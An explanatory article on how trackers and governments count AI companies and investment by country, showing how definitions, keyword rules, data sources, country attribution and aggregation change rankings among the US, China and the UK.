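# Counting AI companies, investment and capability across countries: how definitions change the result

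## What it takes to count a country's AI

National AI statistics count the companies, money, research, software, hardware and people involved in artificial intelligence in each country. Governments cite them in national strategies, journalists use them to report who is ahead, and researchers use them to study how the technology spreads. AI activity has no shared international standard like the one statistical offices use to calculate gross domestic product. The numbers come from trackers, which are datasets or reports that regularly count AI activity by country. Universities, think tanks, international organisations and private firms publish these trackers, using different methods.

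The choice of measure can change the order of countries even within one report. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion for AI companies in the United States, $12.4 billion for those in China and $5.9 billion for those in the United Kingdom. China ranks second by investment but third by number of newly funded AI companies, with 161 compared with 1,953 in the United States and 172 in the United Kingdom. Over the whole period from 2013 to 2025, China also ranks second by number of companies, with 1,766 to the United Kingdom's 1,057.

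These figures are compatible. The investment total includes all dollars raised, even in later rounds for companies that first raised money years ago. The company count includes each newly funded firm once, however much it raised. Either larger rounds or more money for older firms could produce the Chinese pattern, and the country totals alone don't show which.

Every measure of a country's AI rests on five choices. Whoever produces it must decide what AI means (the concept), turn that meaning into a practical test (the counting rule), choose records to test (the data source), assign each match to a country (country attribution) and add up the results (aggregation). The example used below is an invented company that sells software for finding tumours in medical scans. It is registered in Delaware, its engineers work in Toronto, its investors are Chinese, and it trains its software on rented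 chips in Norway.

### Who publishes the counts

Stanford's AI Index, first published in late 2017, largely compiles data from other organisations. The analytics firm Quid, for instance, supplies the company and deal data, and GitHub supplies the data on public code. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a companion product that turns such indicators into country rankings. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which publishes investment statistics among other things. In February 2026 the OECD added the OECD.AI Index, a framework for measuring national AI capabilities and governments' progress in carrying out the organisation's AI Recommendation (OECD, 2026).

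The *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, covers research, patents and investment. As of November 2021, CSET had research data for 217 countries and territories but patent data for only 52 countries' patent offices. Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on individual models, chips and companies. Its staff select "notable" models by hand for their performance, citations, use or historical importance.

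Other publishers produce composite indexes, which scale, weight and add several indicators to give each country a single score. Puerta Pereira compares the main ones in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. The Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise Media, ranks 83 countries on 122 indicators of investment, innovation and implementation. The consultancy Oxford Insights uses about 40 indicators to judge how ready some 190 governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 countries on their preparedness for AI. WITSA (2026), a federation of technology industry associations, has launched an unrelated index with the same name as Tortoise's, covering 128 economies.

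### The concept, and why it does not yield a count

Member countries approved the OECD's current definition of an AI system in November 2023. It covers any machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The OECD adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

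Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on the word "infers" in the OECD's definition. The imaging firm's software clearly qualifies, because it learned from earlier scans how to estimate the chance of a tumour from a new one. The OECD also includes knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down expert knowledge for the machine to reason with, but the line between these and ordinary software is unclear.

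The OECD (2024) explained in a memorandum that the definition is meant to state what an AI system is for the purposes of its Recommendation on AI. The definition covers systems, while trackers count firms, deals, papers and people. A hospital that runs the imaging software uses an AI system, but the definition doesn't settle whether the hospital, the software's maker or both count as AI organisations. It also sets no threshold for how much AI an organisation must use to be counted, which leaves open the case of a bank with one fraud-detection model among thousands of programs. Applying the definition strictly would also require inspecting the software, which is impractical across millions of companies. The OECD doesn't attempt this in its own investment statistics. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* identifies AI firms using a commercial database's industry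 categories and automated keyword analysis of company descriptions.

Better wording would not remove the problem, because AI is a general technique that firms use in many industries. Stanford HAI sorts private AI investment into 25 focus areas, including drones, legal technology, retail, and medicine and healthcare. Medicine and healthcare alone drew $11.75 billion in 2025. The imaging firm would fit just as well in a count of medical technology companies. AI firms received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from 30% in 2022, according to the OECD's count. Much of that rise is surely a real shift of money, but some of it may come from firms that started to describe themselves as AI firms, and the totals don't show how much.

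What counts as AI also changes over time. The AI Index's figures on AI jobs come from Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements against a list of more than 300 AI skills. Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition, along with a new group for AI agents. The topic list that Stanford HAI uses to find AI papers gained over 150 AI topics in its January 2025 version, for a total of 2,369. A longer list still gives a consistent series if it is applied to all past years. But anyone who compares this year's edition with last year's will mistake some of the effect of the longer list for growth. The OECD gives a similar warning about its investment data, because the concepts its algorithm treats as AI may change between versions.

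### The counting rule and its errors

According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". To be counted, a company must also have raised more than $1.5 million. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) notes that this threshold is not adjusted for inflation.

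Suppose the imaging firm's website advertises "automated tumour detection using neural networks". The page contains none of the four terms, so the search misses a firm that any sensible concept of AI would include, which is a false negative. If the firm adds one of the terms to the page, the search will count it as an AI company, even though its product hasn't changed. The opposite error, a false positive, occurs when a dealer in second-hand scanners passes the keyword test by calling them "AI-ready". The Lightcast list can also produce false positives, because it includes "Screen Reader", "Servomotor" and "Sorting Algorithm", and a job advertisement needs only one listed skill to count as an AI job. Read literally, this rule counts a vacancy for a technician who repairs servomotors as AI hiring.

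A looser rule misses fewer AI companies but wrongly counts more firms as AI companies. CSET says there is "no single objective definition" of an AI company, and it accepts a firm on any of three grounds: a keyword match in its description, an "artificial intelligence" tag in the company database Crunchbase, or a record of AI papers or patents in another CSET dataset. A single AI patent could therefore bring in the imaging firm even if its website never mentioned AI. The rule also puts long-established companies that apply AI methods in the same category as start-ups that develop them. CSET acknowledges that its rule will include some firms that other analysts leave out and omit some that they include.

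Errors distort a comparison most when their rates differ between countries. If two countries have 200 AI firms each, and a rule finds 90% of the firms in one and 60% in the other, the counts will be 180 and 120, giving the first country a 50% lead that doesn't exist. Language is an obvious source of such differences. CSET's classifier, the software that labels papers as AI or not AI, works only on English-language publications, so CSET adds a search for English and Chinese key phrases to pick up Chinese work. Britain's count of newly funded companies is 172 and China's is 161, so a modest difference in error rates would be enough to reverse their order.

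### The data source

A count can include only what is in its source database, even if its rules are perfect. Quid draws on two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase, while the OECD uses a third, Preqin. According to the OECD's methodological note *Preqin data*, the firm's country is one of the fields that Preqin provides. For 2025, the OECD reports $13.9 billion of venture capital for Chinese AI firms and $13.8 billion for British ones, whereas Stanford HAI's total for China is twice its total for Britain. The two sources cover somewhat different kinds of financing, so some difference is unsurprising, but almost all of it is in the figures for Britain.

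When two countries are this close, their ranking also depends on the period the data cover. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry placed the United Kingdom second and China third using OECD statistics for January to September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *72% of AI Venture Capital Goes to the U.S* (2025). In the end-of-year figures, China was slightly ahead. Three large deals made up about half of the British total for the year, and Preqin often adds smaller deals retroactively, so revisions to the data could change the order again.

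Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the number of Chinese AI companies in 2025 at more than 6,200, nearly forty times Stanford HAI's 161. Most of the gap arises because the minister counted all existing companies, while Stanford HAI counted only those newly funded in a single year. Shares of the world total should be easier to compare, but they differ too. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports over 5,100 Chinese companies out of more than 35,000 worldwide, or about 15%. China's share of the newly funded companies in the AI Index for 2025 is under 5%. The difference probably reflects a combination of a low rate of new private funding in China, a more generous Chinese counting rule and thin coverage of Chinese firms in Western databases.

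### Country attribution

The imaging firm has ties to four countries. Which of them gets the credit depends on what the tracker is counting.

| What the tracker counts | Attribution rule | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Headquarters in the company database (Stanford HAI, CSET) | United States or Canada, depending on the address on file |
| Its research papers | Authors' affiliations (Stanford HAI, CSET) | Canada |
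| Its patents | Office of first filing (CSET) or first grant (Stanford HAI) | United States, if it goes there first |
| Its public code | Project owner's internet address (Stanford HAI) | Canada |
| Its investors' money | Headquarters of the investor or the fund's manager (CSET) | China |
| The chips it uses | Physical location | Norway |

The right rule depends on the question. Counting by physical location suits a question about electricity demand, but it doesn't show who owns the software. Readers go wrong when they use a figure built for one question to answer another. CSET warns that its patent figures show where inventors file, not which country's inventors own the most patents. About half of the applications filed in the United States come from abroad.

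Investor nationality is especially hard to determine. CSET would class a fund headquartered in San Francisco as American even if most of its investors were Chinese. If the imaging firm's backers had invested through such a fund, China would not appear in the table. The OECD credits about 2% of the world's AI venture investment to investors from the Cayman Islands and suggests that tax regimes may be part of the reason.

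### Adding up

An item with ties to several countries can be counted whole or fractionally. Whole counting gives each country full credit. In CSET's example, a paper with two French authors and one Spanish author adds one paper to France's total and one to Spain's, so the national totals sum to more than the number of papers. Fractional counting divides one credit among the countries, and the result depends on the rule chosen for dividing it. The OECD splits each investment equally among the investors' countries. If two Chinese funds and one Canadian fund put $90 million into the imaging firm, China and Canada get $45 million each, even if the Canadian fund contributed only $5 million. Whole counting would credit each country with the full $90 million.

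Rankings also depend on whether figures are adjusted for population. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Singapore is a leader especially when the indicators are per person, and the company counts in the AI Index show the same pattern. Singapore, with about six million people, had 49 newly funded AI companies in 2025, or roughly eight per million, compared with a little under six per million in the United States and about one per nine million in China. Per-person figures are useful for measuring how thoroughly AI has spread through an economy but poorly suited to comparing scale, because training a leading model takes a certain quantity of chips regardless of a country's population. Composite indexes require further choices, since their makers must put dollars, papers and people on a common scale before weighting them.

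### Whether the number measures the thing

A count can follow its rules and still mislead. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure, so it depends on the claim as much as on the data. The IMF index includes fixed telephone lines per 100 inhabitants and a score for postal reliability. These are defensible signs that an economy can absorb digital services, but they are close to useless as evidence that a country could build an advanced model. A headline that presents the IMF's ranking as a table of "AI powers" therefore treats a measure of readiness to use AI as a measure of the ability to build it. Puerta Pereira lists reliance on broad or non-AI indicators as a limitation of the IMF, Oxford Insights and Tortoise indexes.

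"Leading in AI" can mean several things. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first in private investment and model development but 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore. Private investment is also a poor measure of all the capital going into Chinese AI. Stanford HAI notes that its own figures leave out government guidance funds, which are state-initiated investment funds that seek both returns and policy goals.

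The count of 172 companies in Britain and 161 in China is fair evidence of one year's flow of private money to new firms, though the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. The comparison is a very poor guide to which country is better able to build leading AI, because it counts a laboratory that trains its own large models the same as a payroll company that has added a chatbot.

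## Which firms count as AI companies

Official business statistics have no category for AI, so they can't separate an AI laboratory from a payroll company. British companies report a Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code for their main activity, and the current codes date from 2007, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from The Data City, which sells an alternative classification. The page gives the example of V7, an AI firm that helps customers deploy AI agents and whose official code is "Business and domestic software development". A payroll company could easily have the same code.

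National accounts have a similar gap. The international rules behind Britain's GDP figures date from 2008 and treat software and research as assets but don't mention AI, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised in September 2026. A 2025 update of the rules does cover AI, and the ONS plans a separate account of what AI adds to the economy, but that account would not list AI firms. Counting them still requires someone to label companies one by one or use software to do it.

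### Labels from text, experts and surveys

The simplest way to identify AI companies is by how firms describe their own business on registration forms, on websites or in investor pitches. The resulting list includes firms that exaggerate their use of AI and misses firms that use AI but have no reason to mention it, such as a maker of hospital software whose customers care only about accuracy.

A keyword search of a commercial database does much the same thing at scale. Quid, which supplies Stanford HAI's company data, tracks over 8 million companies and updates its records weekly, according to Our World in Data. A team of analysts couldn't read that many websites. But a search for "machine learning" can't distinguish firms that build AI from those that resell it or teach courses in it, and it will miss firms with thin or outdated entries.

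The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) classifies firms by their products instead. Its researchers, led by the consultancy Perspective Economics, gathered web text on candidate firms and used language models to assess what each one sells. The study counts firms that provide AI infrastructure, products or services, and excludes those that only use AI developed by others. This test could include the imaging firm even if its website mentioned neural networks but not AI. The researchers concede that the line between using AI and building on someone else's AI "has become increasingly difficult to define". A company that puts its own interface on a rented language model could be counted or excluded. Much of the evidence is still marketing text, so a product test has some of the same weaknesses as self-description.

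Experts can weigh details that a search misses, but only for short lists, and their criteria differ. The Beijing government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026) describes a Hurun Research Institute list of Chinese firms whose core business is AI computing power or algorithms. That rule seems to exclude Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models but earns most of its money elsewhere. *AI Index 2.0*, by the American venture firm Flybridge, gives Alibaba as an example of a core model developer. It describes Flybridge's own list of 20 publicly traded companies, which is unrelated to Stanford's index. Flybridge's examples also include the language-learning app Duolingo, while OpenAI and Anthropic could not qualify because they had no listed shares. Flybridge had to rebuild the list after fifteen months because it had originally selected companies that were giving priority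 to AI, and by 2025 nearly every software company was doing so.

Surveys ask managers whether their organisation uses AI. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI cites, 88% of respondents in 2025 said theirs did in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. Flybridge, citing the payments company Ramp, puts the share of American businesses using AI at about 43%. The samples and methods differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but on either figure, counting every business that uses AI as an AI company would make the term very broad. Surveys are better suited to measuring how far AI has spread. The British government studies firms that make AI separately from firms that use it, which are the subject of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

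### CSET's test of 164 companies

A company's papers, patents and specialist staff are harder to fake than a sentence on its website because they cost more to acquire. CSET found in 2020 that these three measures do not produce even roughly the same list of leading AI companies.

Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky (2020), in *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, began with the 164 companies known to have hired at least two recent graduates of top American doctoral programmes in AI, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. They then ranked the companies by number of those hires (people with dissertations from 2014 to 2019), AI publications of all kinds, papers at top AI conferences, and AI patent families since 2010. A patent family is a set of applications covering the same or similar technical content, and they included families with no patent granted yet. The table lists every company that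 reached the top ten on at least one measure, with its rank and, in brackets, the count. A dash means the company fell outside the top ten on that measure.

| Company | PhD hires | AI publications | Top conference papers | AI patent families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1st (220) | 2nd (978) | 2nd (138) | 3rd (4,632) |
| Microsoft | 3rd (106) | 1st (1,651) | 1st (313) | 2nd (6,115) |
| Siemens | – | 3rd (977) | 3rd (101) | 5th (3,280) |
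| Intel | 9th (28) | 8th (321) | – | 6th (2,603) |
| Facebook | 2nd (115) | – | 7th (33) | – |
| Amazon | 4th (86) | – | 8th (31) | – |
| IBM | 7th (38) | – | – | 1st (9,047) |
| Samsung | – | 4th (730) | – | 4th (3,358) |
| Philips | – | 5th (547) | – | 8th (2,337) |
| Yahoo | – | 6th (441) | 4th (88) | – |
| Mitsubishi | – | 7th (330) | 10th (28) | – |
| NEC | – | – | 6th (50) | 9th (2,334) |
| Apple | 5th (57) | – | – | – |
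| Alphabet | 6th (46) | – | – | – |
| Uber | 8th (32) | – | – | – |
| DeepMind | 10th (24) | – | – | – |
| Bosch | – | 9th (303) | – | – |
| Huawei | – | 10th (233) | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | 5th (81) | – |
| LinkedIn | – | – | 9th (30) | – |
| Sony | – | – | – | 7th (2,525) |
| Baidu | – | – | – | 10th (2,100) |

Twenty-two companies fill the forty places in the four top-ten lists, and only Google and Microsoft appear on all four. IBM ranks first by patents but 30th by top conference papers. Yahoo ranks fourth by those papers, yet CSET found no AI patents for it. Apple hired 57 of the graduates but is outside the top ten on the other three counts. Ford hired 11, Walmart 8 and the arms maker Northrop Grumman 5. A hiring test would therefore count Walmart as an AI company but miss a small start-up whose founders trained elsewhere.

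Arnold and colleagues suggest that conference papers reflect early research, while patents may better reflect a company's capacity to apply and sell the technology. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement between the two measures probably comes from the data. The paper count covers nine conferences and omits four that were missing from CSET's publication database, including NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine learning conferences. The nine include specialist meetings on information retrieval and the web, where Yahoo and LinkedIn could be expected to do well. CSET also identified patent owners by searching for company names, so it could have missed patents held under another name. Yahoo has 88 top papers but no AI patents in the data, which looks more like a matching error than a real absence of patents.

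The results also depend on which related companies are counted separately. CSET treats a subsidiary as separate if it started independently and was later acquired, so it separates DeepMind from Google and LinkedIn from Microsoft. Alphabet, the parent of both Google and DeepMind, has its own entry in the table, which excludes them. Merging all three entries would give 290 hires and open two places in the top ten.

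The study is good evidence that reasonable measures of AI activity can produce very different lists of companies. It can't be used to compare countries, because a Chinese or German company could appear in it only by hiring graduates of American programmes. It is also too old to show which companies lead today.

### What "newly funded" leaves out

The AI Index excludes most of these large companies by counting only firms that have raised private money. A firm must match a keyword and have raised more than $1.5 million, but published descriptions of the funding threshold differ. Stanford HAI describes companies that "have received over $1.5 million in funding since 2013", which suggests a running total. Our World in Data, which republishes the same series, describes firms that received an investment of more than $1.5 million, which suggests a single deal. A firm that raised $1 million twice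 would count under the first reading but not the second.

"Newly funded" is also easy to misread as "newly founded", a mistake that appears in the internal title of the series in Our World in Data's *Newly founded AI companies* (2026). The series counts companies in the year they first raise enough money, so a company that opened in 2016 can appear in the 2025 count. A company that opened in 2025 and is funded only by its customers' payments isn't counted in any year.

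Such self-financed ("bootstrapped") firms are the largest group that the rule leaves out, at least by number. Firms that rely on state money are missing too, because Quid's private investment data exclude government-backed funding. So are divisions of large companies, which draw on the parent's budget and have no funding rounds of their own. Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team, both of which build advanced models, add nothing to the count. Nor does a firm that passed the threshold in an earlier year: OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 without adding to that year's number of American companies. (The money that these firms raise is a separate measure with problems of its own.)

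The number of firms the series covers rose from 2,049 worldwide in 2024 to 3,499 in 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the previous edition's 2024 figures of 1,073 for the United States, 116 for the United Kingdom and 98 for China. Britain was ahead of China in both years, which makes its 2025 lead a little less likely to be a fluke. But that lead was only 11 firms, which is within the range of ordinary revisions. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reports that the American count grew by 77.8%, which implies about 1,098 firms in 2024, 25 more than the earlier edition gave.

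### China's counts, from 161 to 55,000

The main alternative to Quid's count of Chinese AI companies comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives CAICT's figures for September 2025: 6,003 AI companies in China, 13,725 in the United States and 37,664 worldwide, with the United Kingdom third. *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that CAICT's Chinese total had passed 6,600 by June 2026, or 15% of the world's.

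The ministry also publishes totals, which don't quite match those of its own institute. Its figure for September 2025 was more than 5,300, according to *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), an outlook from the Chinese think tank 赛迪智库 (CCID). In January a vice minister put the 2025 total at more than 6,000, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), and by March the minister gave the figure as 6,200.

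Counting company registrations gives a far larger number. China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees business registration, reported 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, up 28% from a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026).

| What is counted | Period | Firms in China |
|---|---|---|
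| Newly funded AI firms (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 161 |
| Newly funded AI firms, all years added (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2025 | 1,766 |
| Existing AI firms (industry ministry) | September 2025 | over 5,300 |
| Existing AI firms (CAICT) | September 2025 | 6,003 |
| Existing AI firms (industry ministry) | 2025 | over 6,200 |
| Existing AI firms (CAICT) | June 2026 | over 6,600 |
| New generative AI registrations (market regulator) | January–June 2026 | 55,000 |

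The minister's figure of 6,200 is nearly forty times Stanford HAI's 161, partly because it includes firms from many years while Stanford HAI's covers only 2025. Quid's total since 2013 is 1,766 firms, 11 times the 2025 figure. Using that total instead leaves a ratio of about 3.5 unexplained. The true remainder is somewhat larger, since some of the 1,766 must have closed or merged by now.

Much of this remainder probably comes from three kinds of firms that the AI Index excludes: firms that never raised $1.5 million, firms with state backing, and subsidiaries of large groups that an official count may list separately. Thin database coverage and a more generous official counting rule, both mentioned above, would add to it. The published totals don't show how much each factor contributes. Britain has an even larger gap, with an official count for 2024 that is 5.5 times the 1,057 British firms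 in Quid's running total, so China's ratio of 3.5 is not in itself a sign that Chinese officials are inflating their figures.

The official figures differ less, but their differences are harder to excuse. For September 2025, CAICT's total is 13% above the ministry's. Taken literally, the ministry's own figures imply that China gained 900 AI companies, or 17%, in the last three months of the year. The ministry more likely changed its source or method, especially since CAICT had already counted 6,003 companies in September.

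The 55,000 registrations cover only six months and only generative AI, yet they come to more than eight times CAICT's total for all existing AI companies. Registering a company records an intention to do business but requires no product, and many of the new companies will never have one. The figure is some evidence of enthusiasm among Chinese entrepreneurs, but a poor measure of how many working AI companies the country has.

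The choice of list changes the size of China's gap with the United States more than it changes China's rank. CAICT finds 2.3 American AI companies for every Chinese one. In Quid's data, the ratio is 5 for the period since 2013 and 12 for 2025 alone. CAICT probably covers small Chinese firms better than small foreign ones, while the databases behind Quid's count probably cover small Chinese firms less well. The true ratio for established companies may well lie between 2.3 and 5. The ratio of 12 compares the numbers of firms now raising private money for the first time.

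### Britain's diversified firms

One category can change a country's total considerably, as it does in Britain. The government's first study, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), counted 3,170 AI companies in 2022. Its *methodological annex* describes a long list of 3,421 candidates drawn from web text using 217 keywords and categories. The total rose to 3,713 in 2023 and 5,862 in 2024.

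The studies divide these companies into two groups. A dedicated company earns its revenue mainly from its own AI technology, whereas a diversified company offers AI as part of a broader business. In 2024 Britain had 3,292 dedicated companies and 2,570 diversified ones. (One table in the 2024 study gives 2,750 diversified companies, but only 2,570 fits the total and the breakdown by size.) Including only dedicated companies would lower Britain's count of AI companies by 44%.

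The distinction between dedicated and diversified companies matters even more for revenue. The researchers count all of a dedicated company's revenue as AI revenue. For a diversified company, they count a share based on an estimate of how many of its employees work on AI. By this method, AI revenue in Britain more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, from £10.6 billion to £23.9 billion. Dedicated companies' revenue fell slightly, from £5.2 billion to £4.9 billion, so all of the net growth came from diversified companies, whose figures depend on the staff estimates.

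Other British lists give different totals. Tech Nation's *UK AI Sector Spotlight 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,300 AI companies with venture capital backing, over twice Quid's total of funded British firms since 2013. The Data City's *Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a list built with the same government department that commissioned the official studies, has 2,046 companies with a combined turnover of £273.8 billion. It includes about a third as many firms as the government counts, but their turnover is eleven times the government's figure for AI revenue. The turnover is probably higher because The Data City includes all the turnover of large companies, while the government tries to count only the part that comes from AI.

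The British government's total of 5,862 AI companies cannot be meaningfully compared with the Chinese government's 6,200. About 70% of the companies in the British total have fewer than ten employees, and 16% have their headquarters abroad, including American companies such as Amazon and Meta. Nothing suggests that the Chinese ministry uses the same rules. At least CAICT and Quid each apply a single method to both countries, whatever its faults.

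### Exaggerated claims

Any method that relies on company text can wrongly count firms that overstate their use of AI. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found no evidence that AI was material to the business of about 40% of them. Outside databases, rather than the firms themselves, had often applied the label. MMC also found that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology companies, which gave firms an incentive to use the label.

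American authorities have since acted against some false claims. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over misleading statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers, many in the Philippines, completed the purchases by hand.

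A company like Nate would easily pass the AI Index rule, because it describes itself as using AI and has raised enough investment. Enforcement can remove only a few such companies from the counts, because regulators pursue people who deceive investors or customers. An accountancy software firm that starts calling its old forecasting tool "AI" is unlikely to face charges, and the claim may even be true under the OECD's broad definition.

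This milder relabelling probably distorts the totals more than fraud does. The UK government's researchers applied stricter criteria in 2024 because references to AI had multiplied in company marketing, and the number of companies still rose by 58%. They accept that the growth in revenue "inevitably includes an element of product and service relabelling". They also attribute the arrival of 165 large companies, including Fujitsu and the London Stock Exchange Group, partly to new AI services and partly to how companies now describe what they sell.

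New start-ups can't explain the whole rise. The total grew by 2,149 in a year, but only about 650 of the companies in the study were registered in 2023, the peak year for registrations. Two years at that rate would add about 1,300, so at least 800 or so of the additions must be older companies that had begun to sell AI or call their products AI, or that earlier searches had missed. The study had better web data in 2024 than before, so the number missed earlier may be large. Companies also leave the list quickly. Of the 3,170 in the 2022 study, 2,116 were still there two years later.

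### Whether the right list depends on the question

Arnold and colleagues argue that nobody needs a single list of AI companies, and they set out a procedure for making a list that suits the question. An analyst worried about foreign access to sensitive technology might first define the population as domestic companies pursuring strategic uses of AI. The analyst would then choose signs of such work, such as highly cited research or skilled staff, and set thresholds that a computer can apply. A threshold might be ten or more papers that mention "machine learning" and have at least 20 citations each, or three graduates of top AI programmes. An analyst studying the general health of the AI sector would use broader criteria and get a different list.

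Which companies belong on the list depends on the question being studied. Walmart belongs in a study of who employs AI researchers but not in a study of AI start-ups, and no single list can serve both. But even a specific question can leave more than one reasonable list. If the question is which companies do the most AI research, Philips ranks fifth in CSET's data by AI publications and 33rd by top conference papers, and both are sensible measures of research. The question also gives no reason to prefer a cutoff of ten papers to one of five.

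Comparisons also need a fixed rule, even if it is imperfect for each country. If Britain and China each use the list that best suits their own policies, the comparison is between 5,862 British companies and 6,200 Chinese ones, counted by different rules. Comparisons over time have the same problem, so Flybridge's rebuilt list can't be compared with the one it replaced. A law that restricts investment in AI companies must also let investors tell in advance which companies it covers.

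Publishing the list of companies, with labels that let others recount it, meets more of these needs than arguing over one total. CSET put its 164 companies online with their paper and patent counts, so readers can rank them by either. The British studies let readers count dedicated and diversified companies separately, and the 2024 edition also tags each company with the technologies it develops or applies. In that edition, 37% of the companies consult on AI deployment and 16% offer training in AI skills. Only 2% have the tag for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. About 60 of the 5,862 companies, or 1%, have the tag for frontier models, the most advanced foundation models, and some of these companies only apply such models.

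## What counts as AI investment

Counting money instead of companies gives a laboratory that trains large models more weight than a payroll firm with a chatbot. But "AI investment" can refer to at least seven flows of money, which pay for different things and partly overlap. Stanford HAI's measure of corporate investment combines four of them: private financing, minority stakes, acquisitions and share listings. These totalled $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. The total excludes state investment funds, public contracts and capital expenditure (company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

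The table gives a recent figure for each flow. The estimate of money from Chinese state funds comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), and the capital expenditure figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The other figures come from Stanford HAI.

| Flow | What the money does | Figure |
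|---|---|---|
| Private financing | Buys shares in unlisted companies | $344.7 billion worldwide, 2025 |
| Acquisitions | Pays owners for control of a company | $214.4 billion worldwide, 2025 |
| Minority stakes and share listings | Buys part of a company, or sells its shares to the public | $22.6 billion together worldwide, 2025 |
| State investment funds | Buys shares with government-led money | $184 billion in China, 2000–2023 |
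| Public contracts and grants | Buys research and services | $20.4 billion in the United States, 2013–2024 |
| Capital expenditure | Builds and equips data centres | About $420 billion by major American technology companies, 2025 |

Only some of this money reaches a company that will spend it on AI. Private financing usually gives the company cash for staff and computing, while the price of an acquisition goes to the previous owners. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and bought the hardware start-up io for $6.5 billion. When a start-up buys another company with cash from a funding round, the same dollars enter the corporate total twice. This can't be rare, because start-ups made 38.4% of the acquisitions of American venture-backed companies in 2025, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by the data firm PitchBook and the US National Venture Capital Association.

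Some deals fit no category well. Google paid $2.4 billion in licence fees to the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its key staff, but did not buy the company. PitchBook counted a $20 billion licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq as an acquisition, although GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* notes that it was not a standard one. That one classification decision covers more money than Stanford HAI records for all private AI investment in China that year. Share listings have a similar problem. CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, raised $1.5 billion when it listed in March 2025, but NVCA (2026) records the listing at $17.1 billion, which is a measure of the company's value.

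### Adding China's state funds

Private AI financing in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1, but the Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds.

The usual estimate of that missing money is $184 billion, from Beraja and colleagues. They began with 1,863 government funds listed in two Chinese investment databases, Zero2IPO and CVSource. About 73% of the funds' money went into other funds, which often invested in further funds, so a list of direct investments would have missed most of the companies that eventually received the money. The researchers therefore used Tianyancha, a database of Chinese company registrations that shows each company's shareholders. They followed the ownership links through up to four layers, until they had connected more than 90% of the money to firms that make goods or provide services.

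The researchers then searched the firms' registered business descriptions for AI keywords. About 1.4 million Chinese firms matched, over 200 times the industry ministry's count of AI companies, because the keywords included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Only 9,623 of these firms received state money, but Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, states that all 1.4 million did.

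Stanford HAI counts $757.3 billion of private AI investment in the United States from 2013 to 2025 and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of 5.7. Adding $184 billion to China's total raises it to $315.8 billion and cuts the ratio to 2.4.

This calculation only illustrates how much state money could matter, and its flaws bias the result in different directions. The state figure covers 2000 to mid-2023, so the calculation includes the American investment boom of 2024 and 2025 but no Chinese state money from those years. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that private investment from 2013 to the end of 2023 was about $362 billion in the United States and $110 billion in China, a ratio of 3.3. Adding the state funds to China's total lowers the ratio to about 1.2.

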